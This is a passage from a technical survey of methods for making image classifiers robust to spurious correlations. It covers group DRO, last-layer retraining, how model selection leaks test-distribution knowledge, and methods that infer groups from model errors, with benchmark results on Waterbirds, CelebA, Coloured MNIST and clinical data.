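The guarantee covers only mixtures of the listed groups. Suppose classifier B's 10% error on waterbirds on land averages a 5% error on gulls, which make up 80% of the group, and a 30% error on pelicans, which make up the rest. At a site where all waterbirds on land are pelicans, its error on them would be 30%, even though the developer listed all four groups correctly. The guarantee also doesn't cover birds photographed against snow. For any distribution that isn't a mixture of the listed groups, some possible pattern of errors is more frequent there than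 in every listed group, so no wider guarantee follows from the group losses alone. A particular model may still do well on such a distribution.

The guarantee also concerns the true group losses, and training only estimates them. For waterbirds on land, the estimate comes from 56 images.

### Retraining only the last layer

Reweighting and group DRO train the whole network with group labels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this is often unnecessary. The last layer of an image network combines a list of numbers computed by the earlier layers, 2,048 of them in ResNet50, into a score for each class. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), replaces only this layer:

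1. Train the network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and use the rest of the network to compute the 2,048 numbers for a set of held-out images with group labels.
3. Keep all held-out images from the smallest group and equally many from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the 2,048 numbers, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.
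5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random selections and average the resulting weights.

This works if ERM has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ERM network on Waterbirds images with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network trained without any of the 240 exceptions scored 38.4% on the ordinary test images and 94% on the grey ones. Both networks could recognise the birds, but the background outweighed the bird in the final score.

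DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about level with group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. The held-out images came from the validation sets, so the developer needs group labels for about 1,200 images on Waterbirds and 19,867 on CelebA, but for none of the training images. Each logistic regression on Waterbirds used a balanced selection of about 500 images. On CelebA, each selection holds roughly 700 if blond men are as rare in the validation set as in the training set.

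The last layer should be fit on images the network has not trained on. When DFR used a balanced selection from the training set instead, it reached 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. The network had already trained on the few images from the small groups, so the features it computed for them differed from those it computed for new images of the same kind. When Kirichenko and colleagues withheld the small groups from the first stage and used them only to fit the last layer, the CelebA result rose to 89.0%.

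Much of the success on Waterbirds depends on pretraining the network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. When the network started from random weights instead, DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.9% to only 53.9%, probably because 4,795 training images are too few to learn what birds look like. Also starting from random weights, it reached 85.0% on CelebA, which is much larger.

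Retraining the last layer can't recover information that earlier layers have lost. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle determined the label. When the digit always predicted the label in training, a new last layer distinguished the vehicles no better than the 61.4% achieved by one fitted to a network trained only on the digits. When the digit failed to predict the label in 1% of training images, the new last layer did almost as well as a network trained without the digits.

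Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, likewise report that networks sometimes discard key attributes towards the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to selected features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### How few group labels are enough

DFR needs about a quarter as many group labels as group DRO needs for training on Waterbirds, and about an eighth as many on CelebA. Another way to use fewer group labels is to train a model on the labelled images to predict the groups of the rest. Spread Spurious Attribute does this. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, it used the same validation labels as DFR and scored 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA.

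Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet using only the balanced validation images, without the training set. It reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, each about four points below DFR. On these benchmarks, then, a developer with a few hundred balanced images gets more of the benefit from having those images than from the method.

*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of labelled images to 50. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the features that a finished classifier passes to its last layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs the features through a wider layer in which few units are active at a time, so that single units tend to correspond to single properties of the image. The researchers use the labelled images to find which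 units are most active when the spurious feature is present, set the top 1% to zero, and pass the reconstructed features to the original last layer.

They tested this on Waterbirds and on ISIC, a collection of photographs of skin tumours. In their version of ISIC, half of the benign tumours but only 0.5% of the malignant ones appear with a coloured bandage, and malignant tumours with bandages are the worst group. The 100 labels in the table are 25 from each of the four groups. The 50 labels come from two groups only, waterbirds on both backgrounds or benign tumours with and without bandages. AlexNet is an older network than ResNet50 and has far fewer layers. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

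| | Waterbirds, ResNet50 | ISIC, ResNet50 | Waterbirds, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.9% | 33.5% | 20.2% |
| Subsampling, 100 labels | 59.0% | 27.7% | 53.1% |
| DFR, 100 labels | 78.4% | 20.6% | 58.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder, 100 labels | 83.3% | 74.9% | 41.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, 50 labels | 81.8% | 74.3% | 45.6% |

The gain on ISIC is large. On Waterbirds with ResNet50, the lead over DFR is only a few points, and each group had 100 test images, so one point corresponds to one image. With AlexNet, the method does worse than DFR and subsampling. With more data (200 labels per group), DFR nearly matches the new method, reaching 83.4% on Waterbirds and 73.0% on ISIC.

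The two-group result removes the need to label landbirds on water if the same units respond to the background for both kinds of bird, because labelled waterbirds are then enough to find those units. Someone still has to decide that the background is the problem and find waterbirds on land.

### Three conditions for a balanced set

To balance a dataset, a developer must name the spurious feature, label it in each example, and find examples of every combination of feature and class label.

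Naming the spurious features may be the hardest of these. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, point out that networks also rely on texture and on frequency patterns in images, and that people cannot see the frequency patterns. Developers cannot write group labels for a feature that nobody has noticed. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the data for DFR's second stage as "unaffected by spurious features", but balancing achieves this only for the features that the developer has named. In a dataset with balanced backgrounds, for example, most of the waterbird photographs may still be sharper than the others.

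Group DRO can still work when the labels record an attribute closely related to the spurious one. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with labels for lipstick instead of gender, and added four attributes that were not the source of the problem (glasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face). Group DRO over the resulting 64 groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is a good stand-in for gender in photographs of celebrities, so the result doesn't show that an arbitrary list of attributes would work.

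The main difficulty with group labels is the effort of collecting them. Ye and colleagues call it a strong assumption that group information is available during training, and Le and colleagues object to the time annotation takes. The results with 50 to 500 labels weaken this objection considerably for features that people can see. In a photograph of a tumour with a bandage, for example, labelling the bandage is much easier than diagnosing the tumour.

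More group labels can't make up for missing combinations of class and spurious attribute. If the training and validation data contain no waterbirds on land, subsampling to the smallest group leaves nothing, reweighting divides by zero, and group DRO can't compute a loss for that group. Very small groups are nearly as bad. CelebA has so few women tagged with a moustache that a balanced set for predicting moustaches would hold only about a dozen images. Each additional shortcut multiplies the number of combinations, so more of them are likely to be empty.

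DFR needs examples that break the spurious correlation only in its second stage. On a five-class version of Coloured MNIST with a complete correlation between colour and class, ERM scored 0% on the worst group. Fitting a new last layer on a second dataset without the correlation raised this to 77.3%. Only the second dataset contained information about which feature to use.

### Whether the developer has to know the test distribution

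One defense of these methods is that they require knowledge of the groups but not of the test distribution. For example, someone who uses group DRO on Waterbirds doesn't have to know whether 5% or 95% of the ducks at a new site will be on land.

Shen and Zhao (2025), in *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, argue that the test distribution does have to be known. To optimise expected performance in use with training data, a developer has to weight each training example by

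$$\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}$$

and this weight contains the test distribution. They add assumptions under which a developer can work out the weights anyway. Every kind of example that occurs in the test data must also occur in the training data. The images within each group must look the same in both. And in the test data, each value of the spurious feature must be equally common within each label. If the group is recognisable from the image, the first two assumptions reduce the weight to the group's share in the test data divided by its share in the training data. The third then supplies the missing test shares, up to the frequency of each label.

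Group DRO does not need the third assumption because it protects against all group proportions at once, so the defence is right on that point. But it aims to limit the worst case, while Shen and Zhao are concerned with the best result on the test distribution that actually occurs. Group DRO also still needs the first two assumptions, which are both claims about the test distribution. The developer has to know that only the proportions will change, and the training data cannot confirm this.

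Experiments on Waterbirds can't test these two assumptions, because its test images come from the same collections of birds and scenes as its training images, so each group looks the same in both. An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues on nine broad ImageNet classes gives some idea of what happens when the test images look different. The researchers refitted the last layer on an existing dataset of objects on random backgrounds. Accuracy rose on objects in front of paintings, a kind of background absent from the refitting data, so the correction carried over to new backgrounds. Accuracy rose only slightly on ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the objects, where the main change is not in the background.

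Protecting against every mixture also lowers average accuracy when the proportions don't change much. In the wider search by Sagawa and colleagues, average accuracy with the training proportions fell from 97.0% under ERM to 93.5% under group DRO on Waterbirds, and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA. DFR lowered it from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. Shen and Zhao attribute such losses to a mismatch between the training objective and the test data.

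In Coloured MNIST, mixtures of the groups formed by colour and label cover every rate of agreement between colour and label, so group DRO would favour shape even if colour still predicted the label better wherever people used the model. Group DRO needs no estimate of the test proportions, but a developer with good reason to expect them to fall within a narrow range can do better by using that range.

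## How model selection brings in knowledge of the test distribution

Some methods train without group labels or test data and still depend on them, because the developer uses them to choose the final model. The developer trains candidate models f₁ to f_m with different settings and keeps the one with the highest score S on a validation set V:

$$\hat f=\arg\max_{f\in\{f_1,\dots,f_m\}} S(f;V)$$

Model selection makes the final model depend on the validation set as well as the training data. If the selection metric is worst-group accuracy, someone has to put a group label on every validation image. If the validation set comes from the test distribution, the developer has used labelled data from that distribution, even though no training step did.

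One of these settings is when to stop training. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network did far better on the worst Waterbirds group after 300 passes through the data than after one. SPARE, a method that trains without human group labels, sorts the images into groups early in training. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that SPARE uses group labels on the validation set to choose the pass at which it sorts them.

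### Knowledge in the score and in the validation set

The two invented bird classifiers from the discussion of group DRO, A (which relies mainly on the background) and B (which relies mainly on the bird), illustrate where model selection can bring in knowledge of the test distribution. The table gives the error a developer would measure with each kind of validation set and score. In the balanced set, each class is split equally between land and water backgrounds, as in the real Waterbirds validation set, and 23% of the birds are waterbirds.

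| Validation set and score | Classifier A | Classifier B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training proportions, average error | 3.2% | 5.4% | A |
| Training proportions, error in the worse class | 5.8% | 6.2% | A |
| Balanced backgrounds, average error | 17.0% | 7.2% | B |
| Balanced backgrounds, error in the worse class | 22.0% | 8.0% | B |
| Either set, error in the worst group | 40% | 10% | B |

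Only the worst-group score selects B when the validation set has the training proportions, but every score, including average accuracy, selects B when the backgrounds are balanced. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set, so a paper that reports choosing its models by average validation accuracy, without group labels, has still used knowledge of the test distribution.

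Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe choosing hyperparameters as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, because one could treat any parameter as a hyperparameter. Like other learning problems, it needs an assumption about how the test data relates to the training data.

### The selection rules in DomainBed

In 2020 the same researchers built DomainBed, a testbed with nine algorithms and seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains. They hid one domain at a time for testing, trained on the others, and compared three ways of choosing the final model:

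- **Training-domain validation** holds back a fifth of each training domain, pools these images, and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that test examples resemble training examples.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** trains a model without one of the training domains, measures its accuracy on that domain, and repeats this for each training domain. The setting with the best average accuracy is then used to train a model on all of them. This assumes that training and test domains are random draws from one larger population of domains.
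- **Test-domain validation**, or the "oracle", keeps the model with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the oracle a valid benchmarking method, because it requires access to the test domain. They report oracle results as a stopgap for algorithms that have no selection rule of their own, and ask researchers to label such results clearly. They also limit access to the test domain by trying only 20 random combinations of settings per algorithm. Each combination is scored once, after a fixed number of training steps, so nobody can use test accuracy to decide when to stop training. Limiting the number of combinations can also make an oracle result too low, because better settings may go untried.

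### Coloured MNIST under each rule

The table shows how the selection rules affect ERM and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which compares several training environments to find features whose relation to the label stays the same. The reversed domain is the usual test domain of Coloured MNIST, but the averages also include the two runs in which one of the other domains was used for testing.

| | ERM, reversed domain | IRM, reversed domain | ERM, average of three | IRM, average of three |
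|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0% | 10.1% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 10.0% | 10.0% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 30.0% | 65.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On the reversed domain, IRM beats ERM by 35 points with oracle selection and by a negligible margin without it. This is because colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in the pooled validation images from the two training domains, while shape does so 75% of the time. Even if one of the 20 IRM runs produced a network that ignored colour, training-domain validation would select one that used colour instead. The oracle uses labelled images from the reversed domain, where colour is right only 10% of the time, so the network that ignored colour would score much higher.

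The oracle also helps ERM, which gains 20 points on the reversed domain with no change to the algorithm. The 55-point gap between an oracle-selected IRM network and an ERM network selected on training domains therefore includes 20 points that come from selection, not from IRM.

Leave-one-domain-out validation is the natural choice when nobody has test data, but it suits this dataset badly. When the reversed domain is the test domain, each trial model trains on one of the remaining two domains and is scored on the other, where colour also predicts the label well. When the reversed domain is a training domain, as in the other two tests, a network that learns colour from one training domain fails on the other, so a network that has learned nothing scores higher, at 50%. This probably explains why ERM reached only about 46% in those two tests, compared with 73% under training-domain validation.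 Because there are only two training domains, holding one out also leaves IRM with nothing to compare the other with.

The choice of rule mattered less on the other six datasets. ERM averaged 69.5% on them with training-domain validation and 70.7% with the oracle, and most of that gain came from Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations. IRM averaged about one point less than ERM under the first rule and nearly two points less under the second. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the domain in these six datasets changes how images look but probably not how they relate to their labels, while in Coloured MNIST it changes that relation. Over all seven datasets, no algorithm beat ERM's average by more than a point under any of the rules.

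### The clinical study's reading

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, concluded from these results that most of the gains on Coloured MNIST vanish when models are selected without using the test environment. They add that most papers proposing domain generalisation methods had used the test environment to select models on this dataset. They think this may explain why methods that did well on Coloured MNIST did not do well on their hospital data.

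They also reran the experiment with a different network, more methods designed to find stable features, and varying amounts of label noise. No method did significantly better than ERM when models were selected on the training environments, and gains appeared only with selection on the test environment. With training-environment selection, test accuracy dropped markedly once more than 15% of labels were flipped. Colour is wrong for 15% of the training images on average, so above that level of label noise, shape is less reliable than colour in training.

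In some runs, methods beat ERM even though both training environments had the same distribution, so the methods had no difference between environments to learn from. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to early stopping on the validation score and to chance variation between batches. This suggests that part of a reported gain can come from how the researcher selects the model rather than from the method itself.

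### Selection on a different hospital

Models can also be selected using labelled data from somewhere other than the training or test locations. Zhang and colleagues tested this on intensive-care records from US hospitals, using the first 48 hours to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They trained on three regions, tested on the South, and selected models using a fifth set of hospitals whose region the database does not record.

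To create a strong spurious correlation, they added a column that copied the true outcome with some errors. In one version, the column was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions, 50% in the selection hospitals and 90% in the South. Other versions had more errors in training. The figures below are AUROCs in the South. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5, and an ERM model trained without the column scored about 0.87.

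| Average error of the column in training | ERM, selected on training regions | ERM, selected on other hospitals | IRM, selected on training regions | IRM, selected on other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.678 | 0.347 | 0.733 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.697 | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.868 |

Where the correlation was strongest, changing the data used for model selection raised ERM's score by 0.37, far more than changing the algorithm did. When models were selected on data from the training regions, none of the seven alternatives to ERM scored above 0.400.

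This worked because Zhang and colleagues knew which column would become unreliable and used that knowledge to design selection hospitals that lay between the training regions and the South. On unmodified chest X-rays, they trained on images from Boston and Stanford, selected on images from Bethesda, and tested on images from Alicante, Spain. ERM's AUROC for pneumonia was 0.718 when they selected on the training hospitals and 0.697 when they selected on Bethesda, a difference well within the variation between runs. Selecting on data from another hospital helps only if that hospital differs from the training hospitals in the same way that the test hospital does.

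### Removing the validation group labels on CelebA

The same problem arises on Waterbirds and CelebA, except that the knowledge comes from group labels instead of a test domain. *Just Train Twice* trains a second model with extra weight on the images a first model got wrong, and it needs group labels on a small validation set for tuning. Learning from Failure (LfF) also trains two networks, the second on the examples where the first has a high loss, and its best-known results depend on validation group labels too.

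Arefin and colleagues list results with and without those labels. Their own method, CoBalT, divides images into regions, clusters the regions into recurring "concepts", and samples training images so that rare concepts appear more often. The figures are worst-group accuracies on CelebA. In the right-hand column, the developer chose by average validation accuracy or had no use for group labels:

| | Validation group labels | No group labels |
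|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 47.7% |
| LfF | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.5% | 40.6% |
| CVaR DRO | – | 36.1% |
| DivDis | – | 55.0% |
| MaskTune | – | 78.0% |
| CoBalT | 88.0% | 81.1% |

CVaR DRO minimises the loss on the fraction of training examples that the model fits worst. DivDis is the method from *Diversify and Disambiguate*. MaskTune hides the part of each image that a first model relied on, then trains further. Without the labels, LfF loses 53 points and Just Train Twice loses 41, and both end up below ERM, as does CVaR DRO.

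The baseline figures in the right-hand column come from the MaskTune paper, so the two columns are not from one controlled experiment. The accompanying average accuracies also look doubtful. LfF averages 85.1% in both cases and Just Train Twice about 88%, although selecting for average accuracy should have given something closer to ERM's 94.9%. These averages may have been copied from the runs with group labels. Still, the drops in worst-group accuracy are probably too large for differences in set-up to explain fully.

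ERM also improves when the developer selects the model with group labels. Selected this way, it reached 79.7% on CelebA in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, 32 points above the ERM figure in this table, though other differences in training may account for some of the increase. Even so, a fair test of Just Train Twice with validation labels should compare it with ERM selected with the same labels, and the gap between them is then about two points.

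### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

One reply is that a developer can get much of the benefit from class labels, which every labelled dataset has. *Change is Hard* found in 2023 that choosing models by worst-class accuracy, without any group information, was surprisingly effective.

On CelebA, selecting for accuracy on blond faces plausibly helps the worst group, blond men, because that group belongs to the rare class. A network that predicts "blond" too rarely misclassifies blond women as well as blond men, so this selection favours networks that do better on both.

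But the score is not sensitive to the spurious correlation itself. Men make up 5.7% of the blond faces in training. If a network's accuracy on blond men rose from 45% to 85% and nothing else changed, accuracy on the blond class would rise by only 2.3 points, and a small drop in accuracy on blond women would cancel that gain. In the bird example, choosing by worst-class error on data with the training proportions gives classifier A, though the margin is so small that slightly different numbers would reverse the choice. With balanced backgrounds, the same rule clearly gives B. The standard Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, so success on it is weak evidence of how the rule would do on an ordinary random split.

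### Inferred groups for validation

Another approach is to infer the validation groups. CoBalT forms one group for each combination of class and concept and selects the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. On CelebA this gave 89.2%, compared with 81.1% for selection by average accuracy and 88.0% for selection with human group labels. On Waterbirds it gave 89.0%, slightly less than the 90.6% from either of the other two methods. The balanced validation set in Waterbirds would explain why selection by average accuracy did so well there.

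EVaLS, the method of *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024), starts from a finished ERM network and splits the validation images at random into two parts. It works as follows:

1. In the first part, take the k images with the highest loss and the k with the lowest loss from each class.
2. Retrain the last layer of the network on these images.
3. Divide each class in the second part into two environments, choosing the division so that the best rescaling of the ERM network's outputs differs as much as possible between them.
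4. Repeat steps 1 and 2 for different values of k and other settings, and keep the model with the highest accuracy in its worst environment.

The division in step 3 is useful if the network relies on the spurious feature. Its confident answers are then usually right when the background matches the bird and often wrong when it doesn't, so the two kinds of image need different rescaling. On the datasets with spurious correlations, the share of the minority group differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between the two environments of a class. A model that fails on the minority group will usually do worse in one environment than in the other, even though the environments don't match the true groups.

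The researchers compared this with the same training procedure and selection by true group labels. These are worst-group accuracies over three runs, with standard deviations. UrbanCars is a dataset of vehicles in which both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the label:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4 ± 2.3% | 47.4 ± 2.3% | 18.7 ± 2.0% |
| Selection by inferred environments | 88.4 ± 3.1% | 85.3 ± 0.4% | 82.1 ± 0.9% |
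| Selection by true group labels | 89.4 ± 0.3% | 84.6 ± 1.6% | 83.5 ± 1.7% |

Replacing the labels causes little or no loss in performance here. CelebA is better evidence than Waterbirds, because on Waterbirds both retraining and selection use images from the balanced validation set.

Selecting by inferred environments may even work better than selecting by group labels when the labels miss one of the spurious features. In another experiment, each picture had an object to classify at the top and a red or green image of a digit or a piece of clothing at the bottom. The kind of lower image and its colour were both correlated with the label, but only the kind was annotated. EVaLS did better on groups formed by both features when it selected models by inferred environments than by the partial annotations. A worst-group score over only the annotated feature can favour a model that relies on the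 unannotated one.

The inferred environments have nearly the same mix of groups on MultiNLI and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. In the minority class of CivilComments, the difference was 0.8 percentage points. The researchers therefore treat both datasets as outside the method's scope. Calculating this difference requires group labels, so someone without them could not use it to check whether the method applies to a new dataset.

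Both replies also depend on ERM having learned the spurious feature. EVaLS uses the ERM network's outputs to divide the examples, and treats the result as a division by a spurious feature. If the network relied mainly on the core feature, the division might instead separate clear photographs from blurred ones, or rare species from common ones. Arefin and colleagues raise a similar objection to XRM, which infers training and validation groups from a model's errors and reached 89.8% on CelebA without group labels. They warn that XRM can do harm when its assumption that models learn the spurious correlation is false.

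Results on ImageNet-9 suggest more modest gains outside the usual benchmarks. ImageNet-9 has nine broad image classes and no standard groups, and one of its tests replaces each image's background with one from another randomly chosen image. Arefin and colleagues selected models on ordinary validation images. Their method scored 80.1% when they selected with inferred groups and 80.3% when they selected by average accuracy, compared with 79.2% for ERM and 78.6% for MaskTune.

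### Limiting leakage from the test domain

Researchers who keep the oracle can try to limit what it reveals by restricting how many models they choose from. Choosing one of 20 models conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the test domain. That is far too little to memorise the validation images' labels, so the limit protects well against overfitting to them. But one bit is enough to determine whether a model should use shape or colour, which is the only thing researchers need to learn from the test domain on Coloured MNIST.

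Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention differential privacy, which here would mean adding random noise to each accuracy before the researcher sees it. If the noise were small enough to leave the scores useful, researchers could still tell 10% from 75%. Choosing one setting for several test domains would keep researchers from fitting it to any single domain, but if colour is unreliable in all of them, researchers could still learn this from the average score.

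Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz discuss a suggestion by Krueger and colleagues to avoid test data completely by choosing the hyperparameters that work best across the domains of a different dataset. The developer then has to assume that a penalty strength that suits one dataset also suits the other. The developer has little reason to expect this if the spurious correlation is much stronger in one of them.

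### When a few labelled test examples are a fair assumption

Model selection can work with very little test data. Suppose a developer has two Coloured MNIST models, one that classifies by shape and one that classifies by colour, and ten labelled images from the reversed domain. If shape and colour are independent given the label, the chance that the colour model scores at least as well as the shape model on those images is below 0.1%. Labelling ten images takes minutes, so a developer who has the images has little reason not to label them.

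Choosing between models requires more labelled test examples when their accuracies are close, as Kostin and colleagues also found. If two models disagree on 15% of images and one is five points more accurate, a developer needs about 240 labelled images for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Rare groups add to the work. If waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the photographs at a new site, the developer has to look through more than 4,000 photographs to find 50 of them.

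If a model will run at one known site, it is fair to assume that a few labels from that site are available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, although some datasets test photograph-trained models on cartoons, the easiest approach for someone who wanted to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them. A developer can also train on such labels. Zhang and colleagues trained an ERM model on X-rays from the Spanish test hospital alone, and it scored 0.841 for pneumonia, while ERM trained on the American hospitals scored 0.718. They found that training on the hospital's own data beat domain generalisation in almost all cases, although such a model learns that hospital's own spurious correlations. A method that uses labelled test data for selection should therefore be compared with methods that train on the same data, such as last-layer retraining, as well as with ERM.

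The assumption is not reasonable for a model that will be used at many sites its developer has not seen. Labels from one new hospital show which model works there. If the correlation with colour is reversed at that hospital but not at the next site, selecting on those labels may pick a model that relies on the reversed correlation and would fail at the next site. Zhang and colleagues advise selecting on the environment, or combination of environments, closest to where the model will run. Several varied sites are better than one, but the developer still has to judge whether the sites without labels will vary in the same ways.

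## Methods that infer the groups

A developer without group labels can try to infer them from a trained model's behaviour. Most methods of this kind train a model that relies on the spurious feature, treat its errors, or clusters of similar examples, as stand-ins for the small groups, and then train again with more weight on those examples. These methods use assumptions about how networks learn in place of group labels, and they work when those assumptions hold for the data.

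### Just Train Twice

The simplest version is *Just Train Twice*:

1. Train a network with ERM for T steps.
2. Collect the error set E, which contains every training example this network misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in E and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a second network on the new set with ERM.
5. Repeat with other values of T, λ and the usual settings, and keep the second network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels.

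The second network minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(f(x),y)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(f(x),y)$$

If the first network classifies Waterbirds purely by background, its error set is exactly the 240 training images whose background doesn't match the bird. With λ = 19, the 184 landbirds on water count as 3,496 images, against 3,498 landbirds on land, and the 56 waterbirds on land count as 1,064, against 1,057 on water. The background then no longer predicts the label, and the method needs no background annotations in the training set.

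Error sets from real datasets are messier. Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM, closing 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. It also lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. These results depend on the group labels in step 5. Without them, the method does worse than ERM on CelebA.

CVaR DRO has a similar aim but comes with a formal guarantee. It minimises the average loss on the worst-fitted fraction α of the training examples, and no group that makes up at least α of the training data can have a higher average training loss, however the groups are defined. To cover the smallest group in Waterbirds, α would be about 1.2%, or 56 images. The guarantee is very cautious, since the 56 worst-fitted images may have nothing in common except that they are hard to fit. CVaR DRO also recalculates which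 examples to emphasise in every batch, while Just Train Twice fixes its error set once. Just Train Twice did substantially better in the original experiments.

### Learning from Failure and environment inference

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train the two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that makes it more biased, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1:

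$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its cross-entropy gradient, and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%. Training therefore gives more weight to examples the network already gets right. Early in training, most of these examples fit the spurious correlation.

The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy, with a weight on each example equal to

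$$\frac{\ell_1}{\ell_1+\ell_2}$$

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the cross-entropy losses of the first and second networks on that example. A duck on a lawn with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75. A duck on a lake with losses of 0.05 and 0.45 gets 0.1. Unlike the fixed error set of Just Train Twice, these weights change throughout training.

Nam and colleagues tested this on a version of Coloured MNIST with ten digits, in which most images of a digit have that digit's colour. In the test images, colour and digit are unrelated:

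| Training images with the matching colour | ERM | Learning from Failure | Group DRO with colour labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |

Environment inference (EIIL), which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel proposed in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2021), turns a model's errors into environments instead of weights. It starts from a finished reference model f, usually an ERM network, and looks for a division of the training data on which f behaves as differently as possible. If qᵢ is the degree to which example i belongs to an environment, the search maximises

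$$\Big\|\nabla_{w}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} q_i\,\ell\big(w f(x_i),y_i\big)\Big|_{w=1}\Big\|^2$$

This gradient measures how much rescaling the model's outputs by w would change the loss in that environment. More confident outputs would lower the loss where f is usually right and raise it where f is usually wrong. The search therefore tends to put examples that fit the feature f relies on most in one environment and examples that contradict it in the other. A method such as IRM then trains on the two environments. EVaLS divides examples in a similar way, but uses the environments only to choose between trained models.

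### The simplicity assumption

All three methods assume that the first model relies on the spurious feature, normally because that feature is easier to learn than the core one. Nam and colleagues checked this by exchanging the two roles. They trained a network to name the digit while colour was correlated with it, then trained another to name the colour while the digit was correlated with it. They did the same with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects, after applying a different kind of image corruption to most pictures of each object. Accuracy is again on images in which the two features are unrelated, and the correlation held in 99% of the training images:

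| To be predicted | Correlated feature | Trained with the correlation | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Object | Corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Corruption | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The correlation badly misleads a network trained to predict one of the two attributes but barely affects a network trained to predict the other. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) reports the same asymmetry in medical images. A network trained to recognise pneumonia quickly learned which collection each X-ray came from, but a network trained to recognise the collection showed almost no sign of learning who had pneumonia.

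ERM needs no correction when the core feature is the easier one to learn, but a developer who doesn't know whether it is may correct ERM anyway. Suppose that in training, the core feature, shape, indicates the right label 90% of the time and colour 75%, independently given the label, and that the first network follows shape. The error set is the 10% of images on which shape is wrong. With λ = 9, shape is right for only half the weighted images, while colour is still right for 75%, so the second network learns colour. If colour later agrees with the label only 10% of the time and shape still agrees 90% of the time, the correction lowers accuracy from 90% to 10%.

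EIIL fails in the same way. It would put the images that shape classifies correctly into one environment and the rest into the other. Shape would then look completely unstable, while colour would be right 75% of the time in both environments, so IRM would keep colour and discard shape.

A developer with group labels on the validation set would notice this and choose λ = 1, which makes Just Train Twice identical to ERM. The developer can therefore use those labels both to tune the method and to determine whether the simplicity assumption holds.

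### When the errors are not exceptions

The recipe also needs the first model to make errors on examples that contradict the spurious correlation. If that model fits the training data perfectly, E is empty and the second round of training is ordinary ERM. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network fit its training data perfectly after 300 passes, but still misclassified 40% of its worst group at test time. Just Train Twice avoids an empty error set by stopping the first network early, after T steps. If T is too small, however, the error set fills with ordinary images the network hasn't yet learned, so the validation labels are used partly to choose T.

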